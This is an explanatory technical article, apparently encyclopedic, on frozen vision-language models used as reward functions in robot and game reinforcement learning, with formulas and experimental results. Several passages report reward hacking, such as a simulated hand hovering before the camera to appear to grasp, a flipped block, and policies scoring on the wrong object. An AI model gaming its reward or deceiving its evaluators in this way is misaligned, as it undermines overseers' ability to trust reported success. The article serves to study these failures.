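# Frozen vision-language models as reward functions, and how policies exploit them

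## Reinforcement learning, reward and image-text models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Engineers have usually written a reward formula for each task or had people score the agent's attempts. A newer approach uses a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images and text together. The VLM receives camera images of the agent and a sentence describing the goal, and its output serves as the reward. In many of these systems, the VLM's weights, the numbers it learned in its earlier training, stay fixed while the agent learns.

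### A robot told to kneel

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, taught a simulated humanoid robot to kneel. They described the task only as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

The simulation's state at any moment includes the position of the robot's body, how far each joint is bent, and how fast the robot is moving. An observation is whatever a sensor reveals of that state, here a picture of the robot from a fixed camera. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers often assume, for simplicity, that the observation reveals the full state. That assumption is unreliable for pictures, because a camera in front of the robot may show that its knees are close to the floor but not whether they touch it, while the simulator stores the exact distance.

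The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions. Here, an action sets how hard to drive each joint. At each step, the policy picks an action, the simulator computes the next state, and the agent receives a reward. One complete attempt at the task is an episode. Rocamonde and colleagues trained for ten million steps in episodes of 100 steps, or 100,000 attempts at kneeling.

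What the agent maximizes is the return, the sum of the rewards along an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. For the humanoid it was 0.95, so a reward fourteen steps away counts about half as much as one now. A few low-reward steps of bending and balancing can therefore be worthwhile if a long stretch of high-reward kneeling follows. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to favor actions that lead to higher returns, and it has no other information about what behavior was intended.

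The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook places the computation of reward outside the agent, even when the hardware that does the computing is inside the robot's body. The reward defines the agent's task, so it "must be beyond [the agent's] ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may know exactly how the reward is computed, but it has to earn the reward by acting.

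### Why people look for an alternative to formulas

The same chapter advises designers to reward the outcome they want, not the steps they expect to lead to it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. The advice is sound but hard to follow for visual tasks.

A reward function for kneeling is hard to write by hand. The simulator's standard humanoid task is standing up, with a reward based on the height of the robot's center of mass. If the reward favored a low center of mass instead, lying flat on the floor would score higher than kneeling. A bonus for knees that touch the floor would also reward crawling, and a further term for an upright torso might still reward a robot that passes through the right pose while toppling over. Rocamonde and colleagues had no formula for kneeling and relied on a human rater, whose rule required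 both knees on the floor and excluded losing balance and "kneeling in the air". They presumably added the last exclusion after watching some videos.

Two older cases show the same difficulty. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing a reward for a simulated robot's backflip. The reward multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a weighted sum of height, joint effort and backward sliding. It worked, but the flip was less elegant than one learned from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips, which took a person under an hour. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block upside down. According to a discussion of *Specification gaming* on the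 forum LessWrong, the reward was a fixed bonus for a bottom face more than 3 cm up, so lifting the block higher would have earned nothing extra. A fuller formula would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is easy to miss one of these conditions, and that checking an outcome is often easier than specifying it.

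*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes systems in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code based on the results. The resulting rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. The study also tested some of the human-written rewards used as the baseline. On HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than three quarters of the available reward for walking or crawling, and raters found all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies did about as well by hopping while facing backward and by rocking in place. The only raters were two of the study's authors, but a robot rocking in place is clearly neither walking nor crawling.

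Code is also limited, whoever writes it, because it needs variables to refer to. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) notes that a dense reward, one that gives credit for partial progress, usually requires state information that exists only in a simulator. On a physical robot, nobody can simply look up the height of a block. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes how people instead label episodes by hand or tune brittle hand-made functions through long trial and error.

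A pretrained VLM avoids much of this. It works from the camera image the robot already has. A sentence replaces the formula, so changing the task means changing the sentence. Rocamonde and colleagues used the first prompt they thought of for every task. But accuracy is a problem. When Lee and colleagues scored 22 VLMs on videos of real robots, none did well across all the tasks.

### How CLIP learns to compare pictures with sentences

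The VLM in the kneeling experiment was a version of CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Both encoders produce embeddings of the same fixed length, commonly several hundred numbers, so one can compare a picture's embedding directly with a sentence's.

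The comparison is by cosine similarity. Think of each list as an arrow; the measure is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom divides by the arrows' lengths, so that only direction matters. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. With embeddings of two numbers, a sentence at (3, 4) and a picture at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A picture at (−4, 3) has a similarity of 0 with the same sentence.

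These directions acquire their meaning through training. Radford and colleagues trained the encoders on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. A training step takes a batch of N pairs, embeds every image and caption, and fills an N-by-N table with their cosine similarities. N entries belong to real pairs, and the other N² − N belong to mismatches, such as a photo of a dog with the caption of a bridge. Training changes the weights of both encoders so that the similarities of real pairs rise and those of mismatches fall. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so its table contained more than a billion mismatches.

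In mathematical terms, the model plays a guessing game. Write sᵢⱼ for the similarity between image i and caption j. The probability that the model gives to caption j as the partner of image i is

p(j | i) = exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch, and τ is a learned number that sets how much small differences in similarity count. The loss for image i is −log p(i | i), which is small only when the true caption takes nearly all the probability. A second loss has each caption choose among the images in the same way, and training minimizes the average of the two. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's plain-language account of the project, reports that an alternative approach, predicting a caption's text from the image, scaled badly. In small and medium-sized experiments the matching game was four to ten times as efficient, measured by how well the resulting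 model could classify images it had no specific training for.

Training depends only on relative similarity, which matters for anyone who wants to use the similarity as a score. A true caption only has to score higher than the other captions in its batch, most of which describe something else. A batch will seldom contain both a picture of a kneeling figure and a caption for a crouching one, so training probably does little to make the encoders separate the two. OpenAI found weaknesses consistent with this. CLIP was barely better than guessing at counting objects or judging how close the nearest car was, it struggled to tell apart aircraft variants or flower species, and its answers could change with the phrasing of the labels.

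CLIP is no longer the strongest model of its kind. A successor, SigLIP, keeps the two encoders but replaces the softmax, the formula above that divides probability among the captions, with a sigmoid loss. *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026) credits this change with better performance and training efficiency. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) paired many image encoders with language models and ran the combinations on eleven tests, where versions of SigLIP 2 ranked highest. At the same image resolution and with the same language model, one of them averaged 53.1 against 49.8 for OpenAI's CLIP. Those tests measure question answering, so the ranking may or may not hold when the encoders are used for reward.

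### Models that answer in words

CLIP outputs embeddings rather than text, and a separate calculation turns them into a score. Many newer VLMs take an image and a question and generate a written answer. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual design. A visual encoder embeds the image, a small network called a projector converts the result into the format that a language model uses for words, and the language model generates text from the converted image and the question. The encoder may well be CLIP's. The open model LLaVA-1.5, for instance, connects a CLIP image encoder to the language model Vicuna through a two-layer projector.

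Both designs can reward the kneeling robot. An embedding model gives a similarity reward, computed from the similarity between the picture and the phrase. A model that answers in words gives a judgment reward. It can be asked whether the robot is kneeling, what score from 1 to 5 it deserves, or which of two pictures is closer to kneeling. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of reward in one set of robot experiments. LIV, an embedding model, supplied the similarity between the final image and the instruction, and RoboReward-8B supplied a score on a five-point scale, which was converted to a number between 0 and 1.

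### What freezing means, and what it leaves open

A frozen encoder is a pretrained encoder whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains. In Rocamonde and colleagues' procedure, the program embeds the phrase about kneeling once, before training begins. Then, in each loop, the policy acts, CLIP's image encoder embeds the resulting pictures, and the program adds their similarities to the phrase to the training data as rewards. The learning algorithm then updates the agent's own networks, but not CLIP.

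"Frozen" describes particular parts of a model during a particular period. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) freezes the image encoder and the language model but trains the projector between them, so the complete model's answers still change. RoboReward-8B was trained on thousands of robot videos before Luo and colleagues froze it and used it as a reward.

To check whether a frozen model's scores can be trusted, researchers compare them with the ground-truth reward, the task's true measure of success, which is often read from the simulator and hidden from the reward model. In one of Luo and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It succeeds if the simulator records an opening of at least 54 mm, but the reward model receives only images. The kneeling task had no such measure, so a person watched the videos and counted an episode as a success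 if the robot met the rule for at least half of its 100 steps.

A false positive is a high reward for behavior that does not do the task. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false positives harm learning more than false negatives, in which correct behavior goes unrewarded. Their example uses two instructions, "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". These share nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be close together, and an agent that takes the wrong pill can still get most of the reward. For the humanoid, a false positive might be a deep squat with the knees just off the floor.

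False positives are errors of the reward model, and they can exist before any agent has trained on it. Exploitation, or reward hacking, happens when a trained policy raises the model's score through behavior that fails the task. A policy may never encounter a given false positive, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why training tends to lead policies to these errors. Early on, a higher score usually means better behavior. Strong optimization then pushes the policy towards cases that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. The survey links this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

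An early example involved human judges. In OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that to people watching the clips it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers had to add thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. The hand's behavior was not reward tampering, because it did not alter the mechanism that produced the reward.

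Training an agent does not change the weights of a frozen vision-language model, but over millions of steps it can search for whatever the model scores highly. How much does freezing the model protect against this?

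## Rewards that measure how well an image matches a sentence

The kneeling robot's reward was the simplest that CLIP can provide, the similarity itself. For a camera image o and a goal sentence l, it is

r = cos(f_I(o), f_T(l))

where f_I is the image encoder and f_T the text encoder. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, gives this as the usual definition. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning methods, notes that the goal can also be an image, since both kinds of embedding live in the same space. An influential early system used a more complicated formula, though, and retrained part of CLIP before relying on it.

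### MineCLIP: adapted to a game, then fixed

In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) wanted agents that could follow instructions such as "shear a sheep" in Minecraft, a video game set in a world made of blocks. Agents trained on scores from OpenAI's released version of CLIP never succeeded at any of eight animal and combat tasks, probably because a Minecraft cow looks very little like a real one.

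So they adapted CLIP to the game, using more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos of it. From these they extracted 640,000 short clips, each paired with what the player was saying at the time. Starting from OpenAI's weights, they retrained only the last two layers of the image encoder and of the text encoder. They also added a small network that combines the embeddings of 16 successive frames into one embedding for the whole clip. They trained the model to match clips with narration, just as CLIP had been trained to match images with captions. The resulting model, MineCLIP, stayed fixed while the agents learned.

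During play, the program takes the agent's latest 16 frames and compares them with several sentences at once. One is the goal. The others are negative prompts, descriptions of things the agent is not supposed to do. For "shear a sheep" they might be "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, and the reward is

r = max(P_G − 1/N, 0)

where P_G is the probability of the goal sentence and N is the number of sentences. With four sentences, a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time. A clip with P_G = 0.65 therefore earns 0.40, and a clip with P_G = 0.20 earns nothing. The negative prompts force the score to depend on what separates the tasks. A sheep in the middle of the screen fits both "shear a sheep" and "hunt a sheep", so the sheep alone cannot push P_G very high.

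When Fan and colleagues used P_G without subtracting 1/N, success at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to zero, and success at milking one fell from 64.5% to 8.6%. They don't say why. One plausible reason is that the raw probability gives the agent some reward at every step, whatever it does, and killing the cow ends the episode, so the agent receives no more reward.

The formula had another problem with objects that stay put. An agent told to find a nether portal, a doorway to another region of the game, could learn to stare at the portal from a distance without going closer. For such tasks, Fan and colleagues paid for the change in probability instead:

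r_t = P_G,t − P_G,t−1

Ignoring discounting, these differences add up over an episode to the last probability minus the first, so an agent earns nothing by standing still and staring. This version did badly on the animal tasks, with no successful cow hunts. The paper used the other formula for creatures and this one for the portal and similar tasks.

The table gives the success rates, in percent, for the eight tasks whose outcome the simulator can check. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

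| Task | MineCLIP plus success reward | Hand-written reward | Success reward only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

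Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive with the hand-written rewards because a statistical test found no significant difference. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covered only eight tasks and results varied widely between runs (the standard deviation for milking a cow was 37 points). MineCLIP averaged 37% and the hand-written rewards averaged 45%, although the hand-written rewards used simulator data that MineCLIP did not have.

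On these eight tasks, the agents received guidance from MineCLIP along the way and a ground-truth reward from the simulator when they succeeded. The training program also saved successful attempts for the policy to imitate later. The last column shows that MineCLIP's guidance helped a lot, since agents with only the success reward learned almost nothing except some fighting. But the success reward gives an agent an incentive to finish the task even if MineCLIP's guidance is somewhat inaccurate.

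MineCLIP supplied all the reward on only four "creative" tasks, where its scores were also used to measure success. By this measure, the agents laid carpet in 97.6% of episodes, dug a hole in 91.6%, found a portal in 37.4% and found an ocean in 33.4%. To check the scoring, people collected 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each task, and MineCLIP's classifications matched theirs almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the scoring detects ordinary failures, but a policy trained for a long time to raise the score may fail in ways that the collected attempts don't include.

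Fan and colleagues did notice one way that training could lead the agent to produce video unlike the model's training data. Early policies jerked the camera around, so the video looked nothing like a person's gameplay and the quality of the reward dropped. They added a penalty for abrupt changes of action. Three years later, *FOUNDER* (2025) reused MineCLIP's original formula for a baseline agent in Minecraft.

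### VLM-RM: CLIP as it comes

Rocamonde and colleagues, whose kneeling robot appeared in the previous section, dropped nearly all of this. Their method, VLM-RM, uses the cosine similarity from off-the-shelf CLIP as the whole reward, with no game videos, negative prompts or success signal from the simulator.

Rocamonde and colleagues first tried the method on two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The episode normally ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward, even a constant one, would teach the agent to keep the pole up. The researchers removed that rule, and agents still learned to balance the pole every time. In MountainCar, the agent must drive a car to the top of a hill. The method failed with the standard graphics, which are little more than a line drawing, but worked once the hill and car had realistic textures.

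In the main experiment, the simulated humanoid had to learn eight poses, each from a single sentence. The policies for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits succeeded in 100% of evaluated episodes. The success rate was 64% for hands on hips and 0% for both standing on one leg and crossing the arms. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the humanoid may be unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round. They attribute the poor results for hands on hips and crossed arms to CLIP, because a robot with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing.

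For kneeling, the success rate also depended on how the simulator rendered the scene. With the original colors and camera, it was 36%. More realistic colors for the robot and the background raised it to 91%, and adding a fixed camera angled slightly downward raised it to 100%. CLIP's weights, the robot's body and the sentence were the same in all three cases. The reward for a given pose therefore depends on the rendering as well as the encoder, so freezing the encoder alone does not fix the reward.

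For each pose, Rocamonde and colleagues trained four times from different random starting points and evaluated only the checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy, with the highest CLIP reward. The 100% figures therefore describe the best of four runs and are weak evidence of how often a run succeeds. Choosing by CLIP reward uses no knowledge of the true outcome, so anyone could do the same in practice, and if one of the runs had found a way to get a very high score without kneeling, this rule would probably have picked it. The rating is a bigger weakness, because one person, an author of the paper, judged 100 episodes per pose. Rocamonde and colleagues call their procedure "very basic" and possibly biased, and they published videos so that others could judge for themselves. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, left the humanoid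 out of their experiments because success on it depends on human judgment.

### Projecting out what the task does not need

An image embedding encodes much besides the robot's pose, such as the floor and the lighting. Rocamonde and colleagues proposed goal-baseline regularization to discount some of this extra information. The method requires a second sentence, the baseline, that describes the scene without the goal. For the kneeling task, the baseline is "a humanoid robot".

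Scale all the embeddings to length 1. Call the goal's embedding g, the baseline's b and the picture's s. Let L be the straight line through b and g, and proj_L(s) the point on that line closest to s. The reward is

R = 1 − ½‖α·proj_L(s) + (1−α)s − g‖²

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the picture is pulled onto the line. With α = 0, the formula becomes 1 − ½‖s − g‖², which for arrows of length 1 is exactly the cosine similarity. With α = 1, only the position along the line counts.

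An invented example with three-number embeddings illustrates the effect. The goal is g = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the baseline is b = (1, 0, 0). A frame in which the robot succeeds has the embedding (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), and one in which it fails has (0.8, 0.6, 0).

With α = 0, the successful frame scores 0.6 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.80. The failed frame scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so it gets the higher reward.

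The successful frame scores lower because of its third entry. Its first two entries are 80% of the goal's, so on those alone it would match the goal's direction exactly. But its third entry is 0.6, perhaps because of an odd shadow, while both sentences have 0 there. Cosine similarity falls with any difference in direction from the goal, whether or not that difference is relevant to the task. The failed frame has 0 in its third entry and lies between the baseline and the goal, close enough to the goal to score higher.

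The vector from b to g is (−0.4, 0.8, 0). With α = 1, the successful frame projects to the nearest point on the line through b and g, (0.64, 0.72, 0), which is 90% of the way from baseline to goal. The failed frame projects to (0.72, 0.56, 0), which is 70% of the way. The successful frame gets the higher reward, 0.996 compared with 0.964 for the failed frame.

Because the projection is at right angles to the line, the formula can be split in two:

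R = 1 − ½[d² + (1−α)²e²]

Here d is the distance from the projected point to the goal, and e is the picture's distance from the line. For the successful frame, d² is 0.008 and e² is 0.392. For the failed frame, d² is 0.072 and e² is 0.008. Raising α reduces the penalty for e without changing d, so the successful frame gets the higher reward once α passes about 0.59.

However, e may contain something important. If the third number had recorded whether the robot's knees were touching the floor, α = 1 would have discarded what the reward was supposed to measure. Two sentences define only one direction, and some relevant information may lie outside it. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge this and treat α as a setting to tune. Tuning it properly requires some human labels or a true reward, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

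Regularization helped the humanoid less than the example might suggest. All eight results above used α = 0. On kneeling, regularization brought CLIP's scores closer to human labels of individual frames, mostly for the smaller CLIP models. On the three poses that had failed or half-failed, α = 0.2 made no clear difference and larger values made the results worse. Regularization did help in the textured MountainCar, where the reward then rose much like the slope of the hill.

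### Baumli et al.: compare, then decide yes or no

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, also used off-the-shelf CLIP models with frozen weights but, like MineCLIP, compared the goal with other sentences. A softmax first gives the probability p of the goal among a set of possible goals, using the formula from CLIP's training with the possible goals in place of the captions in a batch. As before, τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. The reward is then 1 if p exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 also ends the episode. The other goals in the set, called negatives, were a random sample of tasks possible in the same environment. The sample stayed the same throughout training so that a given image always earned the same reward.

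Suppose, for example, that τ is 0.01 and β is 0.8, and that an image has a similarity of 0.30 with the goal and of 0.28 and 0.25 with two other sentences. Then p is about 0.88 and the reward is 1. If the 0.28 were 0.295 instead, p would drop to about 0.62 and the reward to 0. Plain cosine similarity would give a reward of 0.30 in both cases. The softmax magnifies small gaps, which is useful because CLIP's similarities for different frames of one scene tend to be close together.

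It also discards the overall level of similarity. Similarities of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05 produce the same 0.88, although that image matches none of the sentences well. The score measures only how well the goal fits compared with the listed alternatives, so it depends heavily on which alternatives are listed, and a failure that resembles none of them can still pass.

Under VLM-RM, a policy can keep increasing its reward by raising the similarity a little at each step. With the threshold, a policy receives nothing extra for raising p from 0.85 to 0.95, and it can collect the reward only once per episode. However, a single image that wrongly crosses the threshold gives the policy the full reward for that episode.

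Baumli and colleagues tested this in Playhouse, a simulated home where the agent has to find, lift or move objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where it has to open particular apps. They trained agents on the CLIP reward alone and recorded the true reward on goals held out from training. The CLIP reward was consistently higher than the true one, so the agents were rewarded for some failures. But the two rose together, and within the training budget the true reward never fell while the CLIP reward kept climbing. This is encouraging, though a longer run might have ended differently.

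The wording of the goal also mattered. In the Android tasks, descriptions of the result, such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android", trained better agents than commands such as "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues think this is because internet captions describe what a picture shows and seldom give commands.

### RoboCLIP: one score for a whole video

All of these designs score the agent while it is still acting. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scores it only after the episode ends. Despite its name, it uses S3D rather than CLIP as the reward model. S3D was trained on narrated videos of people doing everyday activities, and *RoboCLIP* does not retrain it, although those videos contained no robots.

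The program records each 128-step episode, keeps 32 evenly spaced frames and embeds them as one video. The reward is zero at every step but the last, when the agent receives the dot product of the video's embedding with the goal's. This isn't strictly a cosine, because the formula doesn't divide by the vectors' lengths. The goal can be a sentence such as "robot closing green drawer" or a single video of someone doing the task. Sontakke and colleagues also took the embedding of a video of a robot pushing a red button, subtracted the embedding of "red button", added that of "green drawer", and used the result to train a robot to close a drawer.

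A video carries information that a single picture lacks, such as the direction in which a drawer is moving. When Sontakke and colleagues tried an image-only CLIP on the final frame, it gave no useful signal. Still images were enough for VLM-RM because kneeling is a pose, visible in any one frame, and VLM-RM scored every frame. The drawback of RoboCLIP's approach is that it gives one score for 128 actions, so the learning algorithm must determine which of them contributed to it.

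With a text goal, the RoboCLIP agents closed the drawer, closed a door and pressed a button before they had seen any true reward. They scored more than twice as high as agents trained with two established methods of learning from demonstrations. Those methods had only one demonstration, far fewer than they usually need, but they computed rewards from the simulator's exact state, while RoboCLIP used only pixels. On harder tasks, such as opening a faucet, the robot often approached the object but failed to finish until it was trained further on one demonstration.

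In one video used as a goal, a robot arm opened a hinged cabinet with a twirl of the wrist. The trained agent copied the twirl, missed the handle, and still opened the door by pushing near the hinge. The score evidently responded to the style of the movement as well as to its result.

RoboCLIP was intended as a first stage of training, and in the main experiments the agent then trained on the true task reward. Even the results from before that second stage depended on the true reward, because Sontakke and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and then used it to pick the best policy. They note that nobody could do this on a real robot without a person watching. If a policy had improved at first and then drifted into raising the score without doing the task, this selection would also have hidden the drift. Selecting by the highest CLIP reward, as VLM-RM did, would not have hidden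 it.

Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, were more pessimistic about such scores. They plotted the outputs of three frozen models over an episode in which an expert completes a robot task. A good reward should rise steadily, but the models' scores fluctuated, and they concluded that a policy trained on these scores alone was unlikely to settle on a stable solution. They used the scores only to guide early exploration, with a tenth of the total weight alongside a novelty bonus, and then switched to a reward based on the simulator's state.

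### What has followed

Similarity rewards are still in use, often as baselines for newer methods. Some of those comparisons are hard to interpret because of the encoders they use. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) runs plain cosine similarity on OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and *MVR* (2026) reruns VLM-RM on the somewhat larger ViT-H-14. Models of both sizes had scored 0% on kneeling in Rocamonde and colleagues' own tests, where only the largest CLIP worked. *MVR* reasonably chose ViT-H-14 to match the size of its own video model, and it gave RoboCLIP that same video model in place of S3D. These comparisons measure how the reward formulas perform with the substituted encoders more than how the original systems perform.

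*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) keeps the frozen CLIP and the negative prompts but uses the two kinds of similarity separately. Similarity to descriptions of desirable states adds to the reward, while similarity to descriptions of undesirable states counts as a cost, which the learning algorithm tries to keep low. An earlier driving system, VLM-RL, combined the two into a single reward.

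A third line of work modifies the encoder. Koussios and colleagues keep CLIP's original weights frozen but insert small adapters into the image encoder and train them while the agent learns. This training uses facts about the task, for instance that a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left deserves the same reward as one leaning 15 degrees to the right. With a small off-the-shelf CLIP, the agent's training on CartPole succeeded only with the adapters. Many other groups fine-tune the model on robot or human video before the agent starts training, as Fan and colleagues did with Minecraft. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) compared several objectives for this fine-tuning using the same starting model and data, and suggests that much of the apparent progress may come from differences in data and architecture.

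Similarity rewards are appealing partly because they are fast to compute. *Reward-Zero* (2026) measured about 5 milliseconds per frame for CLIP, against about 2 seconds for a model that writes a caption. At those rates, scoring the ten million steps of the kneeling experiment one frame at a time would take 14 hours with CLIP and 231 days with the captioning model. Getting rewards from a model that answers in words therefore requires running many copies of it or querying it much less often.

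## Rewards learned from a model's judgments of images

A judgment reward can be a success verdict, a progress score or a preference between two images. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds all three from the same open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The verdict is 0 or 1, and the progress score runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The comparison gives +1 if the current camera frame is closer to the goal than an earlier one, and −1 if the earlier frame is closer. The model writes each answer in a set format, and a simple program reads the number.

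Wu and colleagues labeled the training frames automatically. They sampled eleven evenly spaced frames from each video of a task and treated a frame 30% of the way through as 30% progress. These labels are rough, since a robot may spend half its time lining up a grasp. Training reduced the progress model's average error against them from 0.378 to 0.302, which is still about three steps on the scale. Even so, when Wu and colleagues froze the models and used them to train simulated robots, all three rewards improved on the starting policy, and the progress score helped most. To save time, they queried the model only at intervals and reused its last answer in between.

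### RoboReward and Robometer

Some systems use an existing VLM without further training. *Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a model such as Gemini 1.5 Pro to analyze a sequence of recorded images and then score each action from 0 to 10. RoboReward and Robometer, both from 2026, first train a VLM on robot data and then freeze it while a policy learns.

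Before building RoboReward, Lee and colleagues tested in simulation which type of reward a VLM should be trained to predict. They fine-tuned a VLM to predict, from a video of a whole episode, either success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, or progress in five levels. On three tasks, policies learned nearly as well from either progress score as from the simulator's true success signal, but much worse from the predicted success or failure. The true signal was also binary, so the binary format didn't cause the gap. A likely explanation is that a wrong success prediction gives a failed episode full reward, while a wrong progress score is often off by only a level or two.

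RoboReward therefore gives each episode a score from 1 to 5. A 1 means that nothing relevant to the goal has changed, and a 5 means that the final state meets every requirement. Most public robot videos show successes, which teach a model little about when to give a low score. Lee and colleagues turned some of these into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video off early. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to "clean the pot on the stove". Together with real failures from another dataset, this gave 45,072 training examples. Adding the manufactured failures reduced the average error of the smaller of the two RoboReward models from 1.45 points to 0.85.

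On a physical robot arm, training against the larger model raised the success rate from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person judged the episodes instead, the policies reached 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the two trained policies differed by only two successes on the drawer task.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robometer* that progress is hard to define for a failed attempt. If a robot picks up a marker, drops it and reaches for it again, it is hard to say what percentage of the task it has done. It is easier to say that the attempt was worse than a successful one. So they trained a VLM on progress scores, mainly from successful videos, and on comparisons between pairs of videos. Many pairs include a failure. Some contain a successful video with a stretch played backward, so that the robot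 appears to undo its work. Others contain a video of a different task, for which the correct progress score is zero throughout. The training data include more than a million robot and human videos, with 21 types of robot.

Robometer starts from a VLM that answers in words, but gets its reward from small networks attached to the VLM. These networks take the VLM's internal state as input and output the progress at each frame, whether the task is complete and, given two videos, which is better. Liang and colleagues also describe TOPReward, which produces a graded number without training. The number is the log of the probability that an ordinary VLM gives to the word "true" when asked whether the robot completed the task.

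On videos from robots and scenes outside the training data, adding comparisons to progress training raised the agreement between Robometer's ranking of attempts and the correct ranking from 0.31 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. Adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. With Robometer as a frozen reward, a physical arm's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes. With the smaller RoboReward model, it reached 55%.

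In that experiment, the reward model also determined when an episode had succeeded and should end. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode and rewarded the mistake. Robometer's training on mismatched instructions targets this kind of error, but Luo and colleagues later found that policies trained against either model can still learn to act on the wrong object.

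### How RL-VLM-F turns comparisons into a reward

A progress score is useful only if the VLM applies the same scale to thousands of images. Picking the better of two images doesn't require a scale. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, used an off-the-shelf VLM, usually Gemini-Pro, to compare images, and trained a much smaller network to turn the comparisons into a reward. The policy and the reward network both start out random. Training then repeats this cycle:

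1. The policy acts, and the program saves the states and camera images that result.
2. At regular intervals, the program draws random pairs from the saved images. On the robot-arm tasks, it draws 40 pairs every 4,000 steps.
3. The VLM describes both images and any difference between them in terms of the goal. A second query supplies that description, without the images, and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the description is unsure or finds no difference. The program discards pairs labeled −1.
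4. The program trains the reward network on the labels collected so far.
5. The program uses the updated network to recompute the reward for every saved step, and the policy continues to learn from these records.

The last step is necessary because the learning algorithm reuses old experience. Without it, the policy would learn from rewards produced by different versions of the network.

The reward network r takes an image and outputs a number. To train it on comparisons, Wang and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that relates scores to choices. For images x₀ and x₁, the network's probability that x₁ is better is

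P = exp(r(x₁)) / [exp(r(x₀)) + exp(r(x₁))]

If y is the VLM's label, the loss for that pair is

L = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

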